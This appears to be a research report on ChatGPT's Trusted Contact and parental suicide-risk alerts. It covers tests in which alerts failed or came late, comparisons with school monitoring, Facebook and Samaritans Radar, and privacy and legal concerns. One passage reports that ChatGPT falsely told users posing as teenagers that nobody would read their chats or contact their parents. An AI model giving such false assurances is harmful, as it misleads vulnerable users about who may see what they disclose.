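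Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and its senior director of AI programs, Robbie Torney, called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) disclosed that the group also receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The funding gives the group a reason to judge OpenAI gently, although an advocacy group also gets more attention for a harsh verdict than for a mild one.

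BrightCanary sells an app that monitors what children type, and Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, recommends it to parents as the reliable alternative. Nelson created an account for an invented 13-year-old, turned on parental alerts and spent several weeks sending explicit messages about suicide. No alert arrived. One account isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and BrightCanary, which profits from parents' distrust of ChatGPT, had no incentive to keep trying until an alert came. But the test lasted for weeks, so a short delay in activating the alerts can't explain the result.

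### More than a dozen accounts and no alerts

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features for users aged 13 to 17. In response, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute said it still wanted to know about missed alerts, the number of linked accounts and how long alerts took to reach parents. It also wanted to know how well OpenAI could recognise teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age, since no parent would receive an alert about them.

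The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test of what it takes to trigger an alert. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each one to a parent account. They played four characters, including one who was suicidal, one who injured herself and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted between a few minutes and an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures within the first few exchanges. None of the accounts produced an alert. The institute could investigate delays and missed alerts itself, but only OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts.

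Some alerts did arrive during the institute's wider study of ChatGPT's replies, in which testers sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks. Psychiatrists had decided beforehand which prompts should lead ChatGPT to suggest a crisis resource, such as a helpline or doctor.

| Linked account, stated age 13 | Prompts sent | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
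| Before the August launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After the August launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Both within the hour of testing on the topic |

The 788 of 792 cases without an alert shouldn't all be counted as misses. The psychiatrists were judging ChatGPT's replies, and their list included signs of psychosis, mania and drug use, which parental alerts don't cover. Parents also wouldn't want a separate alert for every message. But OpenAI didn't repeat either of the later alerts, even though the testers went on discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

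Delivery may have become faster. Common Sense Media often waited more than a day for alerts in autumn 2025, while the two alerts after the August 2026 launch arrived within OpenAI's one-hour target. Two alerts are too few to show that this is now normal. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and Trusted Contact's sample alert doesn't either. The institute wants OpenAI to add the time and publish how long alerts usually take.

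### The dispute over linking

OpenAI rejects the findings, arguing that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). OpenAI told the institute that linking takes about three hours, and has since added this to a help page. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Alerts failed "well beyond that window", according to Fowler (2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*), but Fowler writes for the institute, so this isn't independent confirmation.

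The institute doesn't say how many accounts had been linked for long enough, but even a few would matter. If there were six, a system that caught nine in ten such conversations would miss all six about once in a million attempts, and one that caught half would miss all six less than 2% of the time. These odds are rough, because they treat the conversations as independent and the testers reused the same four characters. OpenAI also didn't begin sending alerts about eating disorders until 10 September, so earlier conversations on that subject couldn't have triggered one. Even so, the test is hard to reconcile with a system that reliably catches explicit talk of suicide.

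A worried parent might link accounts because something seems wrong that evening, with no reason to suspect that the accounts may not be ready for three hours. OpenAI's instructions for Trusted Contact don't mention a similar delay, and users need to know if there is one.

The institute suspects that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and mentions suicide for the first time would be poorly protected. But the accounts also differed in other ways. Those with alerts were paid and had sent hundreds of prompts, which gave the software many more chances to flag something, while the new accounts were free. Nelson's result also counts against the theory, since weeks of explicit messages from one account produced no alert, although OpenAI may have changed the system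 since then.

Human review could also be part of the explanation, because a reviewer might have dismissed a conversation that was obviously staged. Outsiders can't tell whether the software missed these conversations, staff rejected them or OpenAI failed to deliver the alert.

It would be easier to tell where Trusted Contact had failed in a test, because the user warning appears before human review. If a tester saw no warning, the software had probably missed the conversation. If a warning appeared but no alert followed, the failure would have happened during review or delivery. However, each invented crisis would take up a reviewer's time and could delay the review of a real one.

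### What the parental tests suggest for adults

These results suggest that Trusted Contact also misses explicit disclosures if the two features share detection software or reviewers, as seems likely. OpenAI may well use a lower threshold for teenagers than for adults, because it has said it prefers to alert parents when in doubt. A system that misses explicit disclosures at the lower threshold would miss at least as many at a higher one. However, OpenAI may have tuned the adult system separately, and adults who enrol may write differently from testers pretending to be 14.

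A faster service is possible, at least on a smaller scale. The Youth AI Safety Institute says that in its tests of AI mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their makers can expect many conversations to be about distress. Late in the evening, a phone call also has an advantage over a text message because it might wake someone.

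The tests also found that ChatGPT gave users false information about the alerts. When Nelson, posing as the teenager, asked whether the chatbot would tell her parents, it replied that no one would read the conversation or contact them. The institute received a similar assurance in September 2026 on an account linked to a parent. An enrolled user who asks whether anyone else might see a chat could get an equally false answer and then write something they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The user warning would correct the mistake only after they had written it.

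### School monitoring

American schools have used alert systems on a large scale for years. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian scan what students write on school accounts or devices for signs of suicide, violence and other dangers. Gaggle says its staff check flagged material before telling the school. In an emergency they phone school officials, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to visit the student.

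Public records give some idea of how often such alerts are mistaken. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, the Associated Press found in 2025. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework. By their judgment, precision was a little over a third, about half the 71% in the earlier invented example of a million enrolled users. The comparison is rough because Gaggle also flags things such as nudity and drugs, and officials may have been wrong to dismiss some alerts.

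The same investigation found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years, or about one for every seven alerts. This is one of the few figures that connect alerts with what happened next, but it doesn't show how many of the hospitalisations were necessary. Some of the children may have been hours from a suicide attempt, while others may have gone through a frightening experience for no reason.

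Reporters have documented harms unrelated to suicide. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that the software had picked up. In Vancouver, Washington, a public records request gave journalists from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, some of them about depression and suicide. Gaggle had stored the documents without password protection. OpenAI sends contacts no chat text, which avoids one route to such a leak, but its staff must still be able to open the conversations.

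RAND, an American research organisation, looked for evidence that monitoring students' activity prevents suicide. For *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues interviewed school staff and others with experience of monitoring software. Some described at-risk students who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the researchers found little evidence of how large the benefits or harms were, and no comprehensive study of the effect on suicide among young people. They also stressed that alerts are of little use if a school has too few counsellors to respond. This problem is worse for a trusted contact, who has no counsellor on site.

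School monitoring differs from Trusted Contact mostly in consent. A district buys the software, and a student who needs a school account to hand in homework can't realistically refuse. Trusted Contact users choose to enroll and choose who receives alerts, which should make an alert less of a shock. But Trusted Contact doesn't cover the students in RAND's interviews who had told no one, unless they sign up.

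### Facebook calls the emergency services

Facebook began testing automated suicide detection in the United States in March 2017 and extended it to most other countries that November, but not to the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. The software scored posts and live videos for suicide risk, partly based on whether friends had left worried comments. Trained reviewers could then have Facebook show the user sources of support or, if the danger seemed immediate, contact local emergency services.

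Users couldn't opt out of Facebook's alert system and hadn't named anyone for the company to call. The company reported more than 100 welfare checks in one month of 2017. In November 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Facebook had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people over the previous year, or nearly ten a day.

These numbers show that software and reviewers can find people and get someone to their door on a large scale, but not how many of the 3,500 were in danger. Facebook doesn't seem to have published figures on false alarms or missed cases, or said what happened to the people police visited. In 2018, the New York Times described a police report from Ohio in which a woman told an officer she wasn't planning to kill herself, but the officer told her she had to go to hospital for an assessment.

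A trusted contact can ask questions first and has no power to detain anyone, so a false alarm should usually do less damage than one sent to emergency services. But the contact may not respond. For parental alerts, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to involve emergency services if it saw an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Its published description of Trusted Contact doesn't include an equivalent step.

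### Nine days of Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, which runs a British crisis helpline, launched the Samaritans Radar app on 29 October 2014. Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up, and the app then scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed. If a tweet contained certain words or phrases, the app emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to help.

The app looks like a forerunner of Trusted Contact, since it prompted ordinary people to check in on someone they knew. But users signed up to receive alerts about other people's tweets. The people who wrote the tweets hadn't agreed to this, and the app didn't notify them when it sent an alert about them. Each subscriber might follow hundreds of accounts, so the app could monitor a very large number of people with only a few thousand subscribers.

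Critics, many of them people with mental health problems, pointed out that a stalker or bully could use the app to find out when their target was most vulnerable. Samaritans answered, correctly, that the tweets were already public, but the app picked them out from among thousands of others and emailed them to someone. Samaritans then let people opt out, but this only helped those who had heard of the app and asked for an exemption. The charity suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

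No person checked an alert before Radar sent it, so any joke or quotation that matched the list could trigger an alert to a subscriber. Human review would have caught some of those mistakes, but it would not have stopped a stalker from receiving alerts. Preventing that requires letting the person at risk choose who is told, as Trusted Contact does.

### The systems compared

In this table, "errors" means published evidence of false alarms or missed cases, and the entries for schools come from individual districts.

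| System | Who consents | Who reviews | Who is told | Measured delay | Measured errors | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact (2026) | The adult user and the contact | OpenAI's trained staff | One adult the user has chosen | None published; the target is under an hour | None published | None published |
| Parental alerts (2025) | Parent and teenager both agree to link accounts; alerts are then on by default | OpenAI's trained staff | Linked parents | Often over 24 hours in 2025; from under an hour to 3 days in 2026 | No alerts from more than a dozen new test accounts, some of them linked for under 3 hours | None published |
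| School monitoring (Gaggle) | The school district; students have little real choice | Company staff, then school officials | School officials, sometimes parents or police | No comparable public figure | Almost two-thirds of incidents judged non-issues in Lawrence | 72 involuntary hospitalisations from nearly 500 alerts in Polk County; effect on suicide unknown |
| Facebook (2017) | Nobody separately; users could not opt out | Facebook's trained reviewers | The user, or emergency services if danger seemed immediate | None published | None published | About 3,500 people reached in a year; what happened to them is unknown |
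| Samaritans Radar (2014) | The subscriber, not the person who wrote the tweets | Nobody | Any subscriber who followed that person | None published | No reliable public figure | Suspended after nine days |

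## Privacy objections to staff reading flagged chats

Most of the people who raised privacy concerns about Trusted Contact when it launched were journalists and columnists. They had four complaints: software scans intimate writing, strangers read the parts it flags, another person learns of the flag, and people may stop confiding in ChatGPT as a result. No privacy group or crisis-line organisation seems to have published a detailed case against the feature. The clinicians NPR interviewed were mainly concerned with who would sign up.

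The editorial board of Sage.Education raises the fullest objection in its essay *When the Chat Window Watches Back*. Sage.Education makes a dashboard that shows teachers how their students use AI, an interest the board discloses. The board argues that Trusted Contact is monitoring, even if OpenAI means well. It also complains that Canada's privacy commissioner found OpenAI in breach of privacy law the day before the launch, and that Meta uses chatbot conversations to choose advertisements. The Canadian finding concerned training data, so it may be a reason to distrust OpenAI but isn't a fault in this feature. The complaint about Meta doesn't concern OpenAI.

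The essay also distinguishes "surveillance", where the person doesn't know about the watching or doesn't know its rules, from "visibility", where they know and have agreed. Trusted Contact falls somewhere between the two. Enrolled users have agreed to it and get a warning before staff read anything, but they can't know the rules in any detail because OpenAI hasn't defined what counts as a serious safety concern.

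### Software that scans intimate writing

NDTV described ChatGPT as a "24/7 confessional" for people who type out their fears at night, and warned that some users might see alerts as a breach of privacy. *ChatGPT can now warn a friend or family member* (Mokrani, 2026) raises the concern that people will dislike having personal conversations analysed closely enough to trigger human review.

OpenAI's main reply is that the feature is optional. That answers the complaints about staff and contacts, but not the one about software, because OpenAI almost certainly looks for signs of suicide risk in the chats of people who haven't enrolled.

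Several facts suggest that OpenAI also looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in the chats of users who have no trusted contact. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) and *Europe privacy policy* (2026) both allow it to monitor "any Content" on its platforms, and list preventing harm to the user among the purposes for which it uses personal data. Before anyone could enrol, OpenAI had already estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its spokesperson has also said that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a trusted contact when it detects suicidal thoughts, which would be useful only to users without one.

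It is less clear whether staff also read unenrolled users' chats to check for suicide risk. In March 2026, two months before the launch, Futurism asked what OpenAI would do if its monitoring suggested that someone without a trusted contact was in crisis. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for threats to other people. Reviewers would have little to decide without a contact to alert, so they probably don't read these chats for suicide risk, but OpenAI hasn't ruled it out.

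Opting in therefore probably adds just the human review and the possible alert. Someone who objects only to the scanning gains little by staying out. Their objection applies to ChatGPT as a whole, and it is stronger because users have no setting that turns the scanning off.

### Strangers who read the flagged parts

Staff who review chats can see things the user has told nobody else. OpenAI responds to this objection by warning users, so staff at least do not read the chats in secret.

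OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published nine days before the launch, says that staff who assess flagged accounts have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and must follow confidentiality rules. But they also look at the surrounding conversation and at "relevant patterns of behavior over time", which can expose much more than the flagged message. The post is mainly about violence, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the Trusted Contact team works in the same way.

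The number of people affected depends heavily on the threshold. In the earlier example of a million enrolled users, staff read 11,335 conversations a week to send 1,215 correct alerts, or about nine conversations per correct alert. With the higher threshold, they read about two per correct alert but missed more real cases. Mokrani points out that people often express frustration or dark humour without being in danger. Staff would read some of these people's chats unnecessarily.

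OpenAI could avoid this objection by letting software send the alerts without an employee reading the chat. But in the same example, nearly 9,500 more people a week would have a friend or relative wrongly told that they might be suicidal. For most of them, that would surely be the worse loss of privacy, because a sister or husband is more likely to affect their lives than an employee they will never meet.

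### Another person who learns of the flag

The user chose the contact and knew that an alert was possible, but didn't choose when it would be sent and may no longer want that person to know. Sage.Education's editorial board is therefore only half right when it writes that someone "you did not invite into the conversation" finds out about the flag.

A Forbes column gave a blunter argument for leaving people alone, which is that an adult who wants to reach out to someone can do it without an AI company's help. The columnist saw some merit in this but replied that people may be struggling too much to act, or may ignore a suggestion to contact someone. A user who enrols while well has also made an adult's decision to accept help later.

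The alert's limited content also helps protect privacy. Forbes noted that if an alert is a false alarm, the user is at least spared the embarrassment of having a private chat revealed. But the contact still learns that suicide came up, and the user can't undo that. Users can remove a contact at any time, but this helps only if they do it before an alert goes out.

Forbes reports that some people would go further and make a trusted contact compulsory. That would make the objections much stronger, because consent is OpenAI's best answer to most of them. Consent also most clearly separates the feature from Samaritans Radar, which sent alerts about people who had never agreed to them. Mokrani argues, in contrast, that some people who live alone may find it reassuring that somebody could hear about a crisis.

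### Threats to others and referrals to the police

OpenAI's staff also review chats in which users seem to be planning violence, whether or not those users have a trusted contact. OpenAI doesn't describe any warning before staff read those chats.

According to the April 2026 post on community safety, classifiers, reasoning models and other tools pick out possible violations. Trained staff can then dismiss the case, ban the account or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It says its criteria are flexible because someone may be dangerous without naming a target, a means and a time. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI has described no appeal for people who think a Trusted Contact alert was wrong.

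Critics have faulted this system both for the harm it could cause and for doing too little. In 2025, Storyboard18 reported fears of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. Sage.Education's board complains that OpenAI did too little when its monitoring picked up a threat eight months before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Neither criticism is about Trusted Contact, but both show how hard it is to decide when private writing justifies telling someone else.

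OpenAI's last clear statement about adults at risk of suicide is from August 2025, when it said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" out of respect for privacy. Axios reported the same position a week later. In April 2026, OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew it, but wrote that ChatGPT directs people to seek emergency help in the most serious cases, which leaves the user to decide whether to seek it.

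But both of OpenAI's privacy policies allow it to share personal data with government authorities to protect users' safety, and don't limit this to threats against other people. An adult can reasonably conclude that OpenAI doesn't normally call the police about suicide risk, but OpenAI hasn't promised that it never will. The police may also come because a contact calls them, which OpenAI advises contacts to do if the danger may be immediate.

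OpenAI treats teenagers differently. It said in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was in distress, it would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. Dexerto reported this under the headline *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, which could easily make adults think the policy applies to them. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered it potentially "reasonable" to alert authorities when minors express suicidal intent. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often it has done so.

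### Project Lily

People also read ChatGPT conversations to improve its answers. In September 2026, Cox revealed that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise replies to real users, under the internal name Project Lily. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations. One of their tasks is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

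The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. For example, Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that a summary of the user's memories sometimes appears above the prompt. The summary can show what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. OpenAI also warns in its documentation that the filtering model can miss uncommon identifiers.

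A suicidal person's chat could be included in this programme. The contractor would be judging ChatGPT's reply, probably long after the conversation, and wouldn't see a username. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether contractors can report someone who seems to be in danger, or whether it excludes such conversations from the programme.

Users can probably avoid Project Lily by turning off the use of their chats for training, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. But according to its Europe policy, OpenAI also uses content for improvement when someone gives feedback, so a user who has turned training off might still share a conversation by rating a reply.

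In November, the American radio show Here & Now covered the programme in *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026).

### What the promise of a warning covers

OpenAI's help page promises no human review without a warning. That promise can't cover every chat that staff read, although it could seem to out of context. People who haven't enrolled in Trusted Contact never receive the warning, and OpenAI says that staff read some of their chats for signs of violence.

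The three kinds of reading differ in several ways:

| Reason for reading | Whose chats | Warning beforehand | Who else may hear | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | Enrolled users | Yes | The trusted contact | Don't enrol, or remove the contact |
| Threats to others | Any user | None described | The police | No opt-out described |
| Project Lily | Probably users who allow training or give feedback | None described | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | Probably turn off training and give no feedback |

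An enrolled user could have one conversation read for all three reasons but be warned about only one. OpenAI could prevent this misunderstanding by adding "for Trusted Contact" to its promise and linking to a list of the other reasons people read chats.

### No therapist's confidentiality

ChatGPT users sometimes treat it as a therapist. In the United States, a legal privilege generally protects what a patient tells a psychotherapist from being used in court. Altman said in July 2025 that there was no equivalent for conversations with ChatGPT, and that in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that". He called this "very screwed up" and argued for the same kind of privacy people have with a therapist (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*).

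When Altman spoke, OpenAI was already fighting a court order to keep users' chats, including deleted ones. The New York Times and other publishers had sought the order in a copyright case. OpenAI's general obligation to keep new chats ended that September, but a judge later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Therapy isn't completely confidential either. Therapists can usually break confidentiality if a patient is in imminent danger, and in some places they must, so a therapist could also alert a relative. The difference is that a therapist is trained, can talk to the patient first, and answers to a licensing body, and therapy notes are much harder to obtain for a lawsuit.

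Trusted Contact can also create records that wouldn't exist if the user hadn't enrolled, in addition to the chat itself. A flag, a reviewer's decision and an alert are evidence that someone thought the user might be suicidal. In a custody dispute, the other parent's lawyer might ask OpenAI for them. If the other parent was the trusted contact, they would already have the alert.

The same records could be used against OpenAI. Forbes predicts that lawyers would use a case in which a reviewer wrongly decided against an alert, or took two hours over a review that OpenAI aims to finish in one. Sage.Education's board expects OpenAI to defend itself in court by citing the feature as proof that it takes safety seriously. Both could be right, and either way OpenAI has a reason to keep detailed records of some users' crises.

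### Health data under European law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Using sensitive data, such as data about health, requires a further justification, and the EU's highest court has interpreted this category to include information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. A chat about suicidal thoughts is very likely health data, and so is a record that OpenAI flagged it.

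OpenAI's help page cites legitimate interests and, in exceptional cases, vital interests as the legal bases for processing trusted contacts' names, addresses and responses. This section is addressed to the contacts and gives no legal basis for analysing the user's chats.

OpenAI's Europe privacy policy lists chats among the data the company may use to protect users' safety. It gives three possible legal bases for this: a legal obligation, legitimate interests, or the vital interests of the user or someone else. Its example for vital interests is an alert about a teenager. The policy was updated three and a half months after Trusted Contact launched, but it doesn't mention the feature or specify which additional justification OpenAI relies on for health data.

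That gap matters because legitimate interests alone aren't enough to justify processing health data. Vital interests can be, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. That condition covers someone who is unconscious but usually not someone typing to ChatGPT, though there may be an argument for including a person in a severe crisis.

Explicit consent is the obvious solution for enrolled users, who do tick a consent box. OpenAI would have to show that the box clearly covers chat analysis and human review as well as the alert. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and they may be able to do so by removing the contact.

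The legal question is harder for people who haven't enrolled, because they never ticked the consent box. If OpenAI scans their chats for suicide risk, it needs another legal justification, such as a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. OpenAI may have a justification that it hasn't published, so the lack of one in its policy doesn't prove that it is breaking the law. No European regulator seems to have ruled on Trusted Contact.

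Organisations also have a separate duty to tell people what happens to their data. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's highest court held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify anyone. The case arose under parallel rules for EU bodies, but it suggests that OpenAI can't avoid informing users about Project Lily just because contractors don't see their names. OpenAI is much more open about Trusted Contact, at least with people who read the help page.

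American users have fewer general rights, but OpenAI's US policy surprisingly says the company doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". OpenAI may consider a flag to be a judgement about a conversation rather than a person, but it doesn't explain this distinction, and users may not see one after an alert has gone to someone they know.

### How long OpenAI keeps the records

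OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems and automatically deletes temporary chats within 30 days, with exceptions for safety, security and legal reasons. It doesn't say in either privacy policy whether a Trusted Contact flag counts as a safety reason, or how long it keeps the reviewers' decision and a copy of the alert.

Suppose Ruth, the novelist in the earlier example, deletes her chapter and the conversation about it after a false alarm. OpenAI might delete the text within a month, or keep it because staff reviewed it. Even if it deletes the text, a note that Ruth may have been suicidal could remain. She can remove her ex-husband as her contact, but OpenAI doesn't say that this deletes the note.

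OpenAI needs to keep some records for a while to investigate complaints, measure mistakes and check whether reviewers are consistent. It could do most of this with records that omit names and are deleted after a fixed period. European users can ask OpenAI for a copy of their personal data. The copy should in principle include any flag or reviewer's decision unless an exemption applies, but requesting it would be a slow way to find out what reviewers had decided.

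### Whether people would stop confiding

The most serious objection is that Trusted Contact might discourage some of the people it is meant to help from confiding in ChatGPT. Futurism pointed out that some users tell ChatGPT about their troubles because they don't want to tell another person. Sage.Education's board cites a 2025 survey by Cognitive FX, an American clinic, in which nearly half of those who used chatbots for mental health said they chose AI because they feared being judged. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact* argues that closer monitoring may backfire if those most at risk look for ways around it.

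None of these writers has evidence that this is happening, and no one seems to have studied it among Trusted Contact users. But research in therapy, medicine and the army shows that people hide suicidal thoughts out of fear of what will happen if they disclose them.

In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% mentioned unwanted practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Fewer mentioned shame or embarrassment. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospital were reduced or controlled. Everyone in the sample had concealed suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how common concealment is.

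For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation at a Health Care Visit Prior to a Suicide Attempt* (2019), Richards, Whiteside and colleagues interviewed 26 patients who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Some said they hadn't had such thoughts when they filled it in. Others had hidden them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of control over what happened to them. Participants in Ursula Whiteside's later focus groups wanted to choose a trusted person in advance but make contact themselves.

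A larger study, *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller, Grieger and colleagues, 2011), estimated how much people withhold in screening. In an American infantry brigade, 3,502 soldiers had gone through routine health screening. The researchers invited 2,500 of them to complete an anonymous survey as well, and 1,712 did. The soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and interest in treatment two to four times as often in the anonymous survey as in the routine screening. Of those whose answers suggested depression or post-traumatic stress, 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly in the routine screening.

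These findings apply only partly to Trusted Contact. Soldiers may worry about their careers, and therapy clients about being confined to a locked ward. A trusted contact can't directly damage a user's career or confine them, and a user who dreads the contact's reaction can choose someone else or not enrol. People who enrol have decided they want someone to know, so they are probably less likely than average to hide what they feel.

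On the other hand, people can change their minds in a crisis. The contact may call the police, and some people would find it harder to face a parent or partner than a doctor. Many also use ChatGPT because it seems more private than therapy, so they may have more to lose from an alert than a patient who expects a therapist to take notes.

In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million enrolled users were real cases, and 1,215 of them led to correct alerts. If even one in five of the 1,500 stopped mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, correct alerts would fall to 972.

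The effect could also reach people who have never enrolled. Someone who has seen only a headline about ChatGPT warning friends or calling the police might stop confiding in it, even though it has no contact to alert for them. Clearer information would help these people and might help enrolled users too, since the therapy clients in Blanchard and Farber's study feared a consequence they couldn't predict or control. OpenAI could explain what an alert leads to, when it would involve the police and what it keeps afterwards, without revealing what triggers a flag.

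OpenAI could test whether enrolment makes people hold back by showing the invitation to a random half of eligible users for a few months and comparing how often each half talks about suicidal thoughts. Comparing users before and after they enrol would be misleading, because many will sign up when they are already feeling worse. Fewer conversations about suicidal thoughts in the invited half would suggest concealment, but those users might be turning to friends instead, so OpenAI would also have to ask a sample of them whether they had held anything back. Their answers would be more trustworthy in an anonymous survey than in ChatGPT.
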